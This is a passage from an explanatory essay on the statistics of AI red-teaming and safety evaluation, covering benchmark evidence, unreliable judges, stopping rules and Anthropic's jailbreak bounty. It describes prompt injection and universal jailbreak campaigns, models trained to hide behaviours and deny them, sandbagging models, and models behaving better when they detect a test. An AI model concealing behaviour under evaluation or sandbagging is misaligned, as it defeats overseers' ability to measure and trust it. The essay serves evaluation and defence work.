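The table of demands still implies an upper limit on K relative to H. Releasing the software has a lower expected loss than holding it when the chance that the next demand fails is below H/K, so accepting it after 4,602 clean demands implies that K is less than 4,604 times H. Under the first rule, accepting it after nine failures implies that K is less than 1,878 times H. The regulator would be acting as if the harm from a failure had fallen by more than half, although it hasn't changed. The second rule keeps the implied limit close to 4,600 times H. With n₀ set to 1, the second rule is the same as comparing the expected losses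 of releasing and holding.

The rules also leave out the cost of testing, so they don't tell engineers when to stop for futility. Software that fails once in 2,000 demands meets the target of one in 1,000. If repairs don't change its failure rate, it will eventually pass under the first rule. Under the second rule, set for the next 46 demands, it has only about a 14 percent chance of ever passing, because failures occur faster than the failure-free demands needed to offset them. The engineers could keep repairing and retesting it indefinitely unless they also account for the cost of continuing.

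## A benchmark that finds no harmful output

Few red teams have anything like the reactor engineers' simulator, so many use a benchmark, a fixed list of harmful requests. AdvBench, a well-known one, has 520 prompts. To work out what it means if a model refuses them all, Kaur compares the hypothesis that the attack success rate p is at an elevated level with the hypothesis that it is half that level, which counts as acceptable.

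### What 520 clean prompts show

The likelihood ratio of a clean run is its probability at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For n independent attempts, this is

Λ = ((1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))ⁿ

Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that the rate is elevated by Λ. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a model at that rate has a 0.5 percent chance of passing all 520 prompts, and a model at half that rate has a 7.4 percent chance. Λ is the ratio of these chances, 0.073, so a clean run cuts the odds by a factor of 13.7. A clean run is weaker evidence when the elevated rate is lower. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, the chances are 59 and 77 percent, and a clean run cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

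Kaur points out that when the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. At that rate, however, both results favour the acceptable rate. A model at the elevated rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure favours the acceptable rate by a factor of 6.8. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a single failure favours the elevated rate by a factor of 1.5.

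### From a loss ratio to a number of prompts

How far the odds need to move depends on the losses. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O be the prior odds that the rate is elevated. Releasing is the better choice if the probability of an elevated rate times L is no more than the probability of an acceptable rate. In other words, the posterior odds must be at most 1/L. The posterior odds are O × Λ, so the clean run must cut the odds by a factor of at least L × O, which takes

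n ≥ ln(L × O) / ln((1 − acceptable rate) / (1 − elevated rate))

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, the clean run must then cut those odds by a factor of 100.

| Elevated rate | Factor by which 520 clean prompts cut the odds | Clean prompts needed for a factor of 100 |
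|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 92,097 |

A regulator who already thought the acceptable rate ten times as likely as the alternative would need a factor of only 10, which takes 458 prompts in the first row.

L is 100 in every row of the table, which assumes that failures become 100 times more harmful as they become 100 times rarer. This may be reasonable when comparing rude replies with weapons advice, but not for a single type of failure. The earlier release example, with K at $1 billion and a holding cost of $1 million, shows how much L depends on the two rates. If the acceptable rate is zero and the elevated rate is 1 in 100, wrongly releasing costs a net $9 million and wrongly holding costs $1 million, so L is 9. The formula then gives 219 clean attempts, as it did earlier for a model that was either sound or broken at that rate.

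In that example, if the elevated rate is twice the acceptable one, L reaches 100 only when the acceptable rate is 0.099 percent, just below the break-even rate of 0.1 percent. Holding an acceptable model would then waste less than $10,000. A regulator who uses both a factor of two and a loss ratio of 100 must therefore believe either that harm rises much faster than the failure rate or that the acceptable model is hardly worth releasing.

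As with the reactor test, even a good model is unlikely to have a clean run. A model with the acceptable failure rate of 1 in 200 has only about a 1 percent chance of passing all 915 prompts.

The remedy is to allow failures and count them, as in Wald's sequential tests. Each failure roughly doubles the odds of the elevated rate, and about 139 more prompts without a failure offset it. A model at the acceptable rate fails less often than that, once in 200 prompts on average, so it eventually passes, after about 2,980 prompts on average. A model at the elevated rate has at most a 1 percent chance of ever passing.

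Requiring a clean run works much better when the two rates are far apart. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000 and the elevated rate is 1 in 100, the test needs 463 clean prompts, and an acceptable model has a 95 percent chance of passing.

### Failures too rare for any benchmark

Kaur assumes that no benchmark can have more than 100,000 roughly independent prompts. If the acceptable rate is still half the elevated one, a clean run of that size cuts the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of 100 only if that rate is above about 1 in 10,900. It halves the odds only if the rate is above about 1 in 72,000. Below these rates, a laboratory needs some other kind of evidence, and a somewhat larger benchmark won't help. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates for the worst ones.

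The ceiling of 100,000 attempts is a judgment about cost. At the earlier price of $10 each, they would cost $1 million, as much as holding the model in the release example. Cheaper attempts would raise the ceiling, but writing 100,000 prompts that really differ from one another may be harder than paying to run them.

A team can also make failures more frequent in the test. One way is to count partial compliance as a failure, though this changes what the team is measuring. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful responses more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times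 as likely as the original to give a harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that failure rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. If the same reduction applied to certification, it would lower the limit from 1 in 10,900 to roughly between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 220,000.

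However, the method needs access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to one exact prompt. Harmless-looking rewrites of a prompt could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A team would still need a wide range of prompts, but it could learn much more from each one.

### Why a successful attack can be poor evidence

The same reasoning applies to a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's replies. Let q₁ be the probability that the attacker's campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The rates below are illustrative. The second row is another invented case, and the other rows use Kaur's rates.

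| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Factor by which one failed campaign cuts the odds | Failed campaigns needed for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 8 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 12 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | No number is enough |

An attack that breaks half of all unsafe models can therefore be more informative than one that breaks 90 percent of them, if the second attack also breaks most acceptable models. A team that chooses attacks by success rate alone may pick the less informative ones.

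Each campaign in the table counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because an expert who chooses each prompt after reading the last reply isn't making independent draws. To get a second trial, the team has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. With a uniform prior, five failed campaigns of a hundred prompts each leave a 1 in 7 chance that the next campaign will succeed. Someone who counted each prompt as a trial would report 1 in 502. Kaur considers this mistake the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method.

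To measure q₁, the team needs a positive control, a model it knows to be unsafe. If the campaign can't break that model, its failure to break a new one is little evidence that the new one is safe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a large set of such controls. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model to try to identify the behaviour, and succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, a failed audit would cut the odds of a hidden behaviour by a factor of only 1.6 with ordinary chat and 2.4 with the tool.

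These averages also combine very different rates for individual behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Five audits that found nothing would almost rule out the first behaviour, but a model with the second would go undetected in all five about one time in five.

The results don't give a value for q₀, and the design makes it hard to obtain one. The agent always ends with ten guesses, so it would also accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports false accusations of this kind. A team of testers received five models, two of which hid their abilities during evaluations. In the first phase, the testers caught one of the two but also accused all three honest models. Five models are too few to estimate a rate, but a test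 that accuses every honest model is useless, however many dishonest ones it catches.

### Prompts that resemble one another

Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, so a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, a clean run would then cut the odds by a factor of 2.2 instead of 13.7.

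Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for clean runs and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. For the same groups and correlation, that model gives a factor of about 3.6. The simple correction therefore discounts the evidence too much in this case, but the beta-binomial model still discounts most of it.

Even when developers publish exact counts, it can be hard to tell what they counted. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't say how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the proportion of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

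Repeated attempts on the same task overlap in a similar way. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the model reads. On a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have reached that level. Some tasks were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so most of the later attempts added little.

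### A test unlike real use

A clean benchmark result shows nothing about the kinds of prompt the benchmark leaves out. Suppose 1 percent of requests after release are of a kind missing from the benchmark, and the model fails on half of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5 percent, five times the break-even rate in the release example, however many benchmark prompts it passes.

Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real questions that people had put to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other, but below 0.06 to the real questions. This gap is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it looks, because most people asking those questions weren't attacking anything, and a good benchmark of attacks should differ from ordinary conversation. A comparison with real attacks would be more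 useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. With a uniform prior, that result implies a 0.5 percent chance of success on the next attempt, but the rate on the graphical system was 17.8 percent. Safeguards matter just as much. In another article, VentureBeat reports that 31.5 percent of attempts to hijack a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and 0.5 percent succeeded with them.

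A later model, Claude Opus 5, had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario is one trial, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 2.3 percent. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts. The browser result is encouraging for browser agents that face similar attacks, but attacks on the model can still succeed.

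More attempts wouldn't remove this doubt. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. With a uniform prior, the chance of success on the next attempt would be about 1 in 6,000, low enough to justify release in the earlier example. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might get through.

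### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 models with published weights. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests, but with 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the answer.

Compliance fell even further, to 12.2 percent, when the prompt said that the situation was real. The experiment therefore shows that a few words can change the success rate by a quarter or more, but it does not show that these models are safer in tests than in use.

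A clean run could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves better in tests than in normal use. Suppose an unsafe model fails once in 100 attempts in normal use, but detects nine out of ten tests and, in those, fails only at the acceptable rate of 1 in 200. A clean run would then need about 9,160 prompts, instead of 915, to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100.

The problem is worse if the model decides once for the whole campaign. If an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of recognising the campaign and behaving perfectly throughout, a clean run of any length can cut the odds that it is unsafe by at most a factor of 20. The regulator who needs a factor of 100 could never approve a model on this evidence. A positive control would help only if it hid its behaviour as well as the new model does. If the control is less aware that it is being tested, the team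 will overestimate q₁.

### How false alarms swamp rare failures

The effect of the grader's presence almost disappeared when Nayan and colleagues used a keyword search as the judge instead of a language model. The drop was from 17.9 to 17.4 percent with the keyword search, compared with 18.0 to 13.2 percent with the language model. When real failures are rare, a judge's false alarms do more damage than its missed failures.

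Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of real failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses. In 10,000 attempts, it would flag the following on average:

| True success rate | Real failures flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

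Less accurate judges have this problem at much higher success rates. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) noticed that most of the successful attacks reported by their own red-teaming software were refusals that quoted the harmful request. They assume, without measuring it, that a simple pattern-matching judge catches 90 percent of real successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of other responses. If 5 percent of attacks succeed, six out of seven reported successes are false. Passing the flagged responses to a second judge, which catches 85 percent of the real successes and wrongly flags 10 percent of the false ones, raises the share of reported successes that are real from 14 to 57 percent. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes, so using two prompts to the same language model probably won't work.

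False alarms also make the campaign much longer. Suppose the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, the acceptable rate is half that, and the team allows failures. With a perfect judge, an acceptable model needs about 30,000 attempts on average to cut the odds of an elevated rate by a factor of 100. With the judge in the table, it needs about 490,000, because a flag is almost as likely at one rate as at the other. If a person checks every flag correctly, the number falls to about 33,000, and that person reads about 350 responses. Checking the flags is clearly better than running 15 times as many attempts.

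Statistical correction is less useful for rare failures. If α is the highest acceptable failure rate, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces it with

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it flags. For the judge in the table, a limit of 0.1 percent becomes 1.089 percent. But the team has to estimate the FPR from responses that people have labelled. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless responses, the 95 percent interval for its FPR runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. That uncertainty is more than ten times the failure rate that the team wants to measure.

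Real judges can be much worse than the one in the table. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human ratings of responses to attacks and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, people rated only the responses that another automated judge had flagged, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result shows that judges are unreliable on suspicious responses, but it doesn't show that they are wrong half the time overall. Taking a vote among the judges wouldn't solve the problem, because on some types of request they nearly all agreed and were still wrong.

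The more responses a team samples, the more chances the judge has to flag a harmless response as harmful. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of requests when they sampled one response to each, and to 74 percent when they sampled 10,000. With 10,000 responses to each request, a judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of requests even if every response were harmless. Their judge was a version of the one that chose the responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and people rated many of those responses harmless, so the 74 percent figure may be much too high.

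A team can also mistakenly record a clean run if its software logs errors as refusals. Noumi and colleagues found that red-teaming tools often count an attack as failed when the judge can't score the response, for example because a filter blocked it or it was cut short. Attacks that were working are especially likely to end this way, so the model looks safer than it is. The team should count unscored attempts separately and leave them out of the clean run.

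### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often compare attack success rates to show that a new model is safer than an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons make sense only if both rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately.

The second condition can fail even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. In their example, attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of the responses from each. On the first model, it catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures, so it reports a success rate of 46 percent. On the second, it catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of failures, so it reports 60 percent. The second model looks much less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

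The prompts may not measure harm either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of attacks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that only one of ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. A model that answers such questions scores worse without being more dangerous, and the benchmark will find no harmful output from a model that refuses everything.

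They also tested whether sophisticated attacks work better than repeating the same request. They sampled 50 responses to each of the same prompts from an older Llama model, using a setting that makes the output more random. At least one response succeeded for 83 percent of prompts. The best of the 17 attacks in the earlier comparison scored 88 percent, also with about 50 tries. The judges were different, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other attacks scored below 60 percent. A team claiming that a new attack is powerful should first compare it with the same number of plain repetitions.

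Even with sound prompts and a perfect judge, comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than most benchmarks contain. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with 80 percent probability requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the probability is 23 percent, so a developer who had halved the failure rate would usually be unable to show it.

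## The UK AI Security Institute's stopping tool for model evaluations

Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to run each prompt in a benchmark. If a benchmark has 200 tasks with 1,000 prompts each, running every prompt five times takes a million calls to the model, many of which may come after the results are already clear. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a free tool called optstop that ends such runs early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, and that frequent model releases leave evaluators less time to test each one.

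Optstop stops sampling when its credible interval for the model's success rate is narrower than a set width. The interval is a range that contains the rate with a stated posterior probability, 97 percent by default. At the default width of 0.05, it extends about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. The rule is based on the precision of the estimate and does not account for how serious a failure would be.

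### Items and groups

The tool applies this rule to both items and groups. An item is a single prompt, which the evaluator runs several times, and a group is usually one model's attempts at one task. The tool stops repeating an item when that item's interval is narrow enough, and it skips the rest of a group when the group's interval is narrow enough.

For pass-or-fail scores, each item has a Beta posterior like the one in the release example. At the group level, the tool lets each item have its own success rate θᵢ and assumes that

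ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σ × zᵢ

where μ is the level of a typical item, σ is the spread between items, and zᵢ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The tool estimates μ and σ from all the items together, so an item with only two or three runs borrows information from the rest. The group's success rate is the average of the θᵢ.

The model assumes that results within a group are interchangeable and that items come up in random order. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper that describes the tool, warns that choosing items adaptively may invalidate the stopping decisions. A red team chooses adaptively when it follows up promising attacks, so the tool, like the Good-Turing estimate, suits only attempts drawn by a fixed procedure.

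Some intervals narrow very slowly, so the tool has a fallback rule for diminishing returns. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is almost flat and isn't getting steeper. If neither rule applies, the group runs to its full budget. AISI overstates the case when it describes the fallback as a sign that more data would add nothing. An interval's width shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so the line always flattens eventually, even if another thousand attempts could reverse a decision.

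The tool also has a safeguard for rare successes. When measured performance is below 1 percent, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so with the default settings the unmultiplied width must be below 0.01. The fallback also becomes five times stricter.

### What the validation tested

*Knowing When to Stop* reports tests in nine settings, one for each combination of score type (pass or fail, a rating from 0 to 10, or a continuous score) and performance level (low, medium or high). Each setting had about 200 items and ten runs per item, or roughly 2,000 planned trials. All the trials ran, and the tool recorded where it would have stopped.

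The stopping tool would have removed between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the score from all trials by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The reduction in trials was largest for continuous scores, at 93 to 97 percent, and was 59 to 84 percent for the pass-or-fail scores that most red teams record.

These results show that the remaining trials would hardly have changed the score, but not that the score was right, because the early-stopped and full scores came from the same run and shared many responses. In simulations where the true rate was known, intervals that should have contained it 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. The savings also depend on how many unnecessary trials the original plan included. Running the same reduced number of trials in random order, without the tool, gave pass-or-fail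 averages within 0.017 of the full score. The tool is therefore mainly useful for finding a sufficient number of trials when the evaluator doesn't know it beforehand.

The low-performance safeguard never triggered in the nine settings. The lowest pass rate was about 5 percent, for an old model on hard mathematics problems. The paper's appendix reports a test of the safeguard on 2,000 synthetic trials with a success rate of about 0.65 percent. Without the multiplier, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7 percent, about four times the true rate. With a multiplier of five, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8 percent. Multipliers of 10 and 50 used most of the remaining trials but added little accuracy.

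The test is good evidence for the multiplier but weaker evidence for the default settings, because the safeguard came on below 10 percent in the test and the default is 1 percent. If the tool compares its own estimate with the cut-off, an estimate of 2.7 percent would have left the default safeguard off, and the run would still have ended after 120 trials. A red team that uses the tool should probably raise the cut-off to 10 percent, as the test did.

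The fallback has a similar gap. It was tested with a tolerance 100 times looser than the default, and at the default tolerance it would not have ended any of the nine main runs.

The safeguard also applies only to scores near zero. Some safety benchmarks score a refusal as a pass, so a model that almost always refuses scores close to 100 percent and gets no extra trials. A red team should therefore score a successful attack as 1 and a refusal as 0.

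### Narrow intervals and wide ones

Precision is a sensible goal for an evaluator who wants to publish a score. If loss is the squared error of the estimate, the expected loss of reporting the posterior mean is the posterior variance, so a narrow interval means a small expected loss. A developer deciding whether to release a model has a different loss function, so the expected loss can be small when the interval is wide or large when it is narrow.

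Take a simplified version of the tool, with one success rate for all attempts and a uniform prior. After n clean attempts, the 97 percent interval runs from zero to

1 − 0.03^(1/(n + 1))

The width falls below 0.05 after 68 clean attempts. With the safeguard on, it must be below 0.01, which takes 348 clean attempts. The posterior mean is then 1/350, or about 0.29 percent. In the release example, where the exposure K is $1 billion and holding the model costs $1 million, releasing has an expected loss of about $2.9 million. The remaining rate is therefore still too high to accept, even though the interval is only about one percentage point wide.

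Stopping there would also be a mistake, because the team still has about an 18 percent chance of reaching 1,959 clean attempts, and at these prices a much smaller chance would justify continuing.

In the opposite case, suppose 10 of the first 20 attacks succeed. The 97 percent interval runs from about 28 to 72 percent, nearly nine times as wide as the default limit of 0.05. But even its lower end is 280 times the break-even rate of 0.1 percent, so the developer should hold the model. Narrowing the interval to the limit would take about 1,860 more attempts, cost $18,600, and almost certainly wouldn't change the decision. Testing is equally pointless for a model with an exposure of only $500,000, because releasing it would cost less than holding it even if every attack worked.

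A team also can't fix the problem by using the tool's estimate in an expected-loss calculation. To keep its computations stable, optstop sets a minimum of about 0.25 percent on each item's success rate. This minimum hardly affects a benchmark score, but in the release example it keeps the estimated loss from releasing at or above about $2.5 million, so the developer would hold the model no matter how many attempts were clean.

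Finally, the group's rate is an average. If one prompt out of 200 always works and the others never do, the average is 0.5 percent, but an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed every time.

### Choosing which prompt to run next

A method first posted in November 2025 keeps the prompts separate. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt its own Beta posterior and count how many prompts have a pass rate above some threshold, such as 90 percent. If γₘ is the posterior probability that prompt m falls short of the threshold, the variance of the count is

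Σ γₘ × (1 − γₘ)

A prompt that is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail adds little to this sum. The method runs the prompt expected to reduce the sum most, updates that prompt's posterior, and chooses again. This is one-step look-ahead with the variance as the loss. The evaluator still sets the total budget.

On two agentic benchmarks (household tasks in a simulated home and questions that require web searches), the method needed 43 to 44 percent fewer runs than going through the prompts in turn. Some of the tasks were clearly easy or clearly hard, so the method could concentrate its runs on the uncertain ones.

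The stopping tool saved no runs on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when passing required a refusal rate above 95 percent. The model refused nearly all the requests nearly every time, so almost every prompt needed the same long check. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95 percent sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95 percent, but only 13 to be equally sure that it is above 80 percent. At thresholds of 80 percent or lower, the tool saved 54 to 84 percent of the runs because it could quickly set aside the prompts that the model always refused.

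Red teams will usually be in the less favourable position, because they need very high refusal rates. Being 95 percent sure that one prompt's refusal rate is above 99.9 percent takes 2,994 refusals. If the model refuses all 100 prompts every time, the total is about 299,000 runs, and changing the order of testing will not reduce it much.

The separate posteriors are still useful for finding weak spots. Kher and colleagues calculated a 90 percent probability that the model refused at least one of the JailbreakBench prompts less than 2 percent of the time, which an average refusal rate would have hidden. But the estimates can depend heavily on the prior. After 200 runs on JailbreakBench, switching among five priors, all symmetric between passing and failing, changed the average error in the count by about 70 prompts out of 100.

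### Limits that hold whenever the team stops

Suppose a red team has no prior it can defend and wants to look at the results after every attempt. It can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one for each attempt, with the guarantee that

P(p lies outside Cₙ for at least one n) ≤ α

With α at 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate. The interval at the stopping point is therefore valid regardless of why the team stopped.

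An ordinary 95 percent limit has no such guarantee. Suppose a model's failure rate is exactly one in 1,000, and a team using a uniform prior stops testing as soon as it is 95 percent sure that the rate is below that. The model passes about 9 percent of the time if the team tolerates up to two failures, and it is certain to pass eventually if the team keeps testing no matter how many failures it sees. As in the dispute over optional stopping, a Bayesian with the right prior can still defend the posterior at any stopping point, but a regulator may not trust the developer's prior.

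Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build confidence sequences from imaginary bets. To test whether the failure rate could be as high as m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that it is lower. Let Xᵢ be 1 if attempt i produces a failure and 0 if it doesn't. After n attempts, the gambler has

Mₙ = Π (1 + λᵢ × (m − Xᵢ)), for i from 1 to n

where λᵢ is the stake, which the gambler chooses before attempt i and which can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − m). If the true rate is m or higher, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's money does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α dollars to α. A gambler who turns $1 into $20 has therefore ruled out m with 95 percent confidence.

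The sample size depends on the stakes. With m at 0.1 percent and the largest possible stake on every attempt, the gambler reaches $20 after 2,995 clean attempts. A conventional test with a fixed sample size needs the same number, so the extra guarantee requires no more attempts when the run is clean. But the first failure takes all the gambler's money, and the test can never succeed after that.

With half the largest stake, a failure takes only half the money, but a clean run must last 5,987 attempts. A reasonable compromise is to put 50 cents into each strategy. The two accounts together reach $20 after 3,530 clean attempts, about 18 percent more than the all-or-nothing version. After one early failure, the gambler needs about 8,760 attempts in total, compared with roughly 4,700 to reach 95 percent confidence under the uniform prior, so the guarantee requires most of its extra attempts after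 a failure.

Other methods can need far more attempts when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that doesn't take into account how rarely failures occur, needs about 1.8 million attempts without a failure to bring the limit on the failure rate down to 0.1 percent, even with a fixed sample size. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses a version meant for continuous checking, which would need about 3.4 million. Its procedure is still useful for a red team because it can end by certifying that the failure rate is within a limit, certifying that it isn't, or reporting that the budget ran out first.

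The betting method's guarantee requires the chance of failure to stay the same whatever the earlier results were, though it doesn't require independent attempts. If ten rewordings of a prompt succeed or fail together, the first result determines the other nine, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Fixed sets of prompts

Two recent papers apply betting methods to benchmarks. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a smaller model to predict scores for unchecked prompts, then selects those where the prediction is likely to be wrong and corrects for that selection. It reached the desired precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer checked prompts than other methods.

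However, the evaluator usually wants to know about all prompts of a certain kind, not just the sample in the benchmark. *CELEUS* widens its interval to allow for this, and widens it more for smaller benchmarks. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, with half of a 5 percent error allowance reserved for this step, the interval widens by about 6.5 percentage points in each direction. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take about 2.2 million prompts. The method can be efficient for measuring ordinary performance, but it can't certify a very low failure rate from a benchmark of normal size.

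*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) used earlier models' results to pick the most informative questions for a new model, but picking questions at random worked better on some datasets. If a selection rule gives some questions a very small chance of being picked, the bets used to compute the interval have to be small, and the interval narrows more slowly.

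### The same clean run under each rule

The next table compares the rules on one clean run, using a single rate for all attempts. The Bayesian rows use a uniform prior, and the expected-loss row uses the prices from the release example.

| Rule | Question it answers | Clean attempts before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 97% interval narrower than 0.05 | What is the rate, to within a few points? | 68 |
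| The same rule with the width multiplied by five | What is the rate, if it is close to zero? | 348 |
| Expected loss, looking one attempt ahead once release is the better action | Is another attempt worth its cost before release? | 1,959 |
| Betting at full stakes, 95% confidence | Is the rate below 0.1%, if no attack ever succeeds? | 2,995 |
| Betting with split stakes, 95% confidence | Is the rate below 0.1%, allowing for some failures? | 3,530 |
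| Sequential Bayesian evaluation | Which prompt should come next, and how many prompts pass? | Set by the evaluator's budget |

Here, the expected-loss rule stops before both betting rules only because of the prices. If K were $10 billion, it would stop after both, and their stopping points would not change.

A team can use the optstop software without adopting its stopping rule. The tool works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, and AISI's *Early Stopping* explains how evaluators can add their own rule. A red team could stop when the expected loss justifies it and publish a confidence sequence for the same attempts. Readers who reject the team's prior or loss function could still use the confidence sequence.

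## What larger attacks found after smaller tests

A team rarely learns whether its clean result was right, because finding out takes a later, different attack on a similar system. One public example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that read a user's messages and the main model's replies and stop any reply that looks harmful. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a clean result from a private campaign against the classifiers and invited the public to attack them.

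Both campaigns looked for a universal jailbreak, one strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that this is the failure to worry about because an untrained person would need help with many steps of making a weapon and couldn't spot a wrong answer. If a weaker jailbreak gave a good answer 60 percent of the time, independently at each step, it would give ten in a row only 0.6 percent of the time. Willison (2025) was disappointed by this choice, because a jailbreak that works on some of the questions still exposes a gap. The private campaign found jailbreaks of this partial kind, but no universal one.

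### The private bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to the private bounty and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The estimate of 4,720 hours comes from usage logs and has a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It may be too high because it relies partly on self-reports. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine contained such answers to more than six questions.

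The system the red-teamers attacked refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unfit for release. Anthropic then built classifiers that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people succeeded on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal.

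| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
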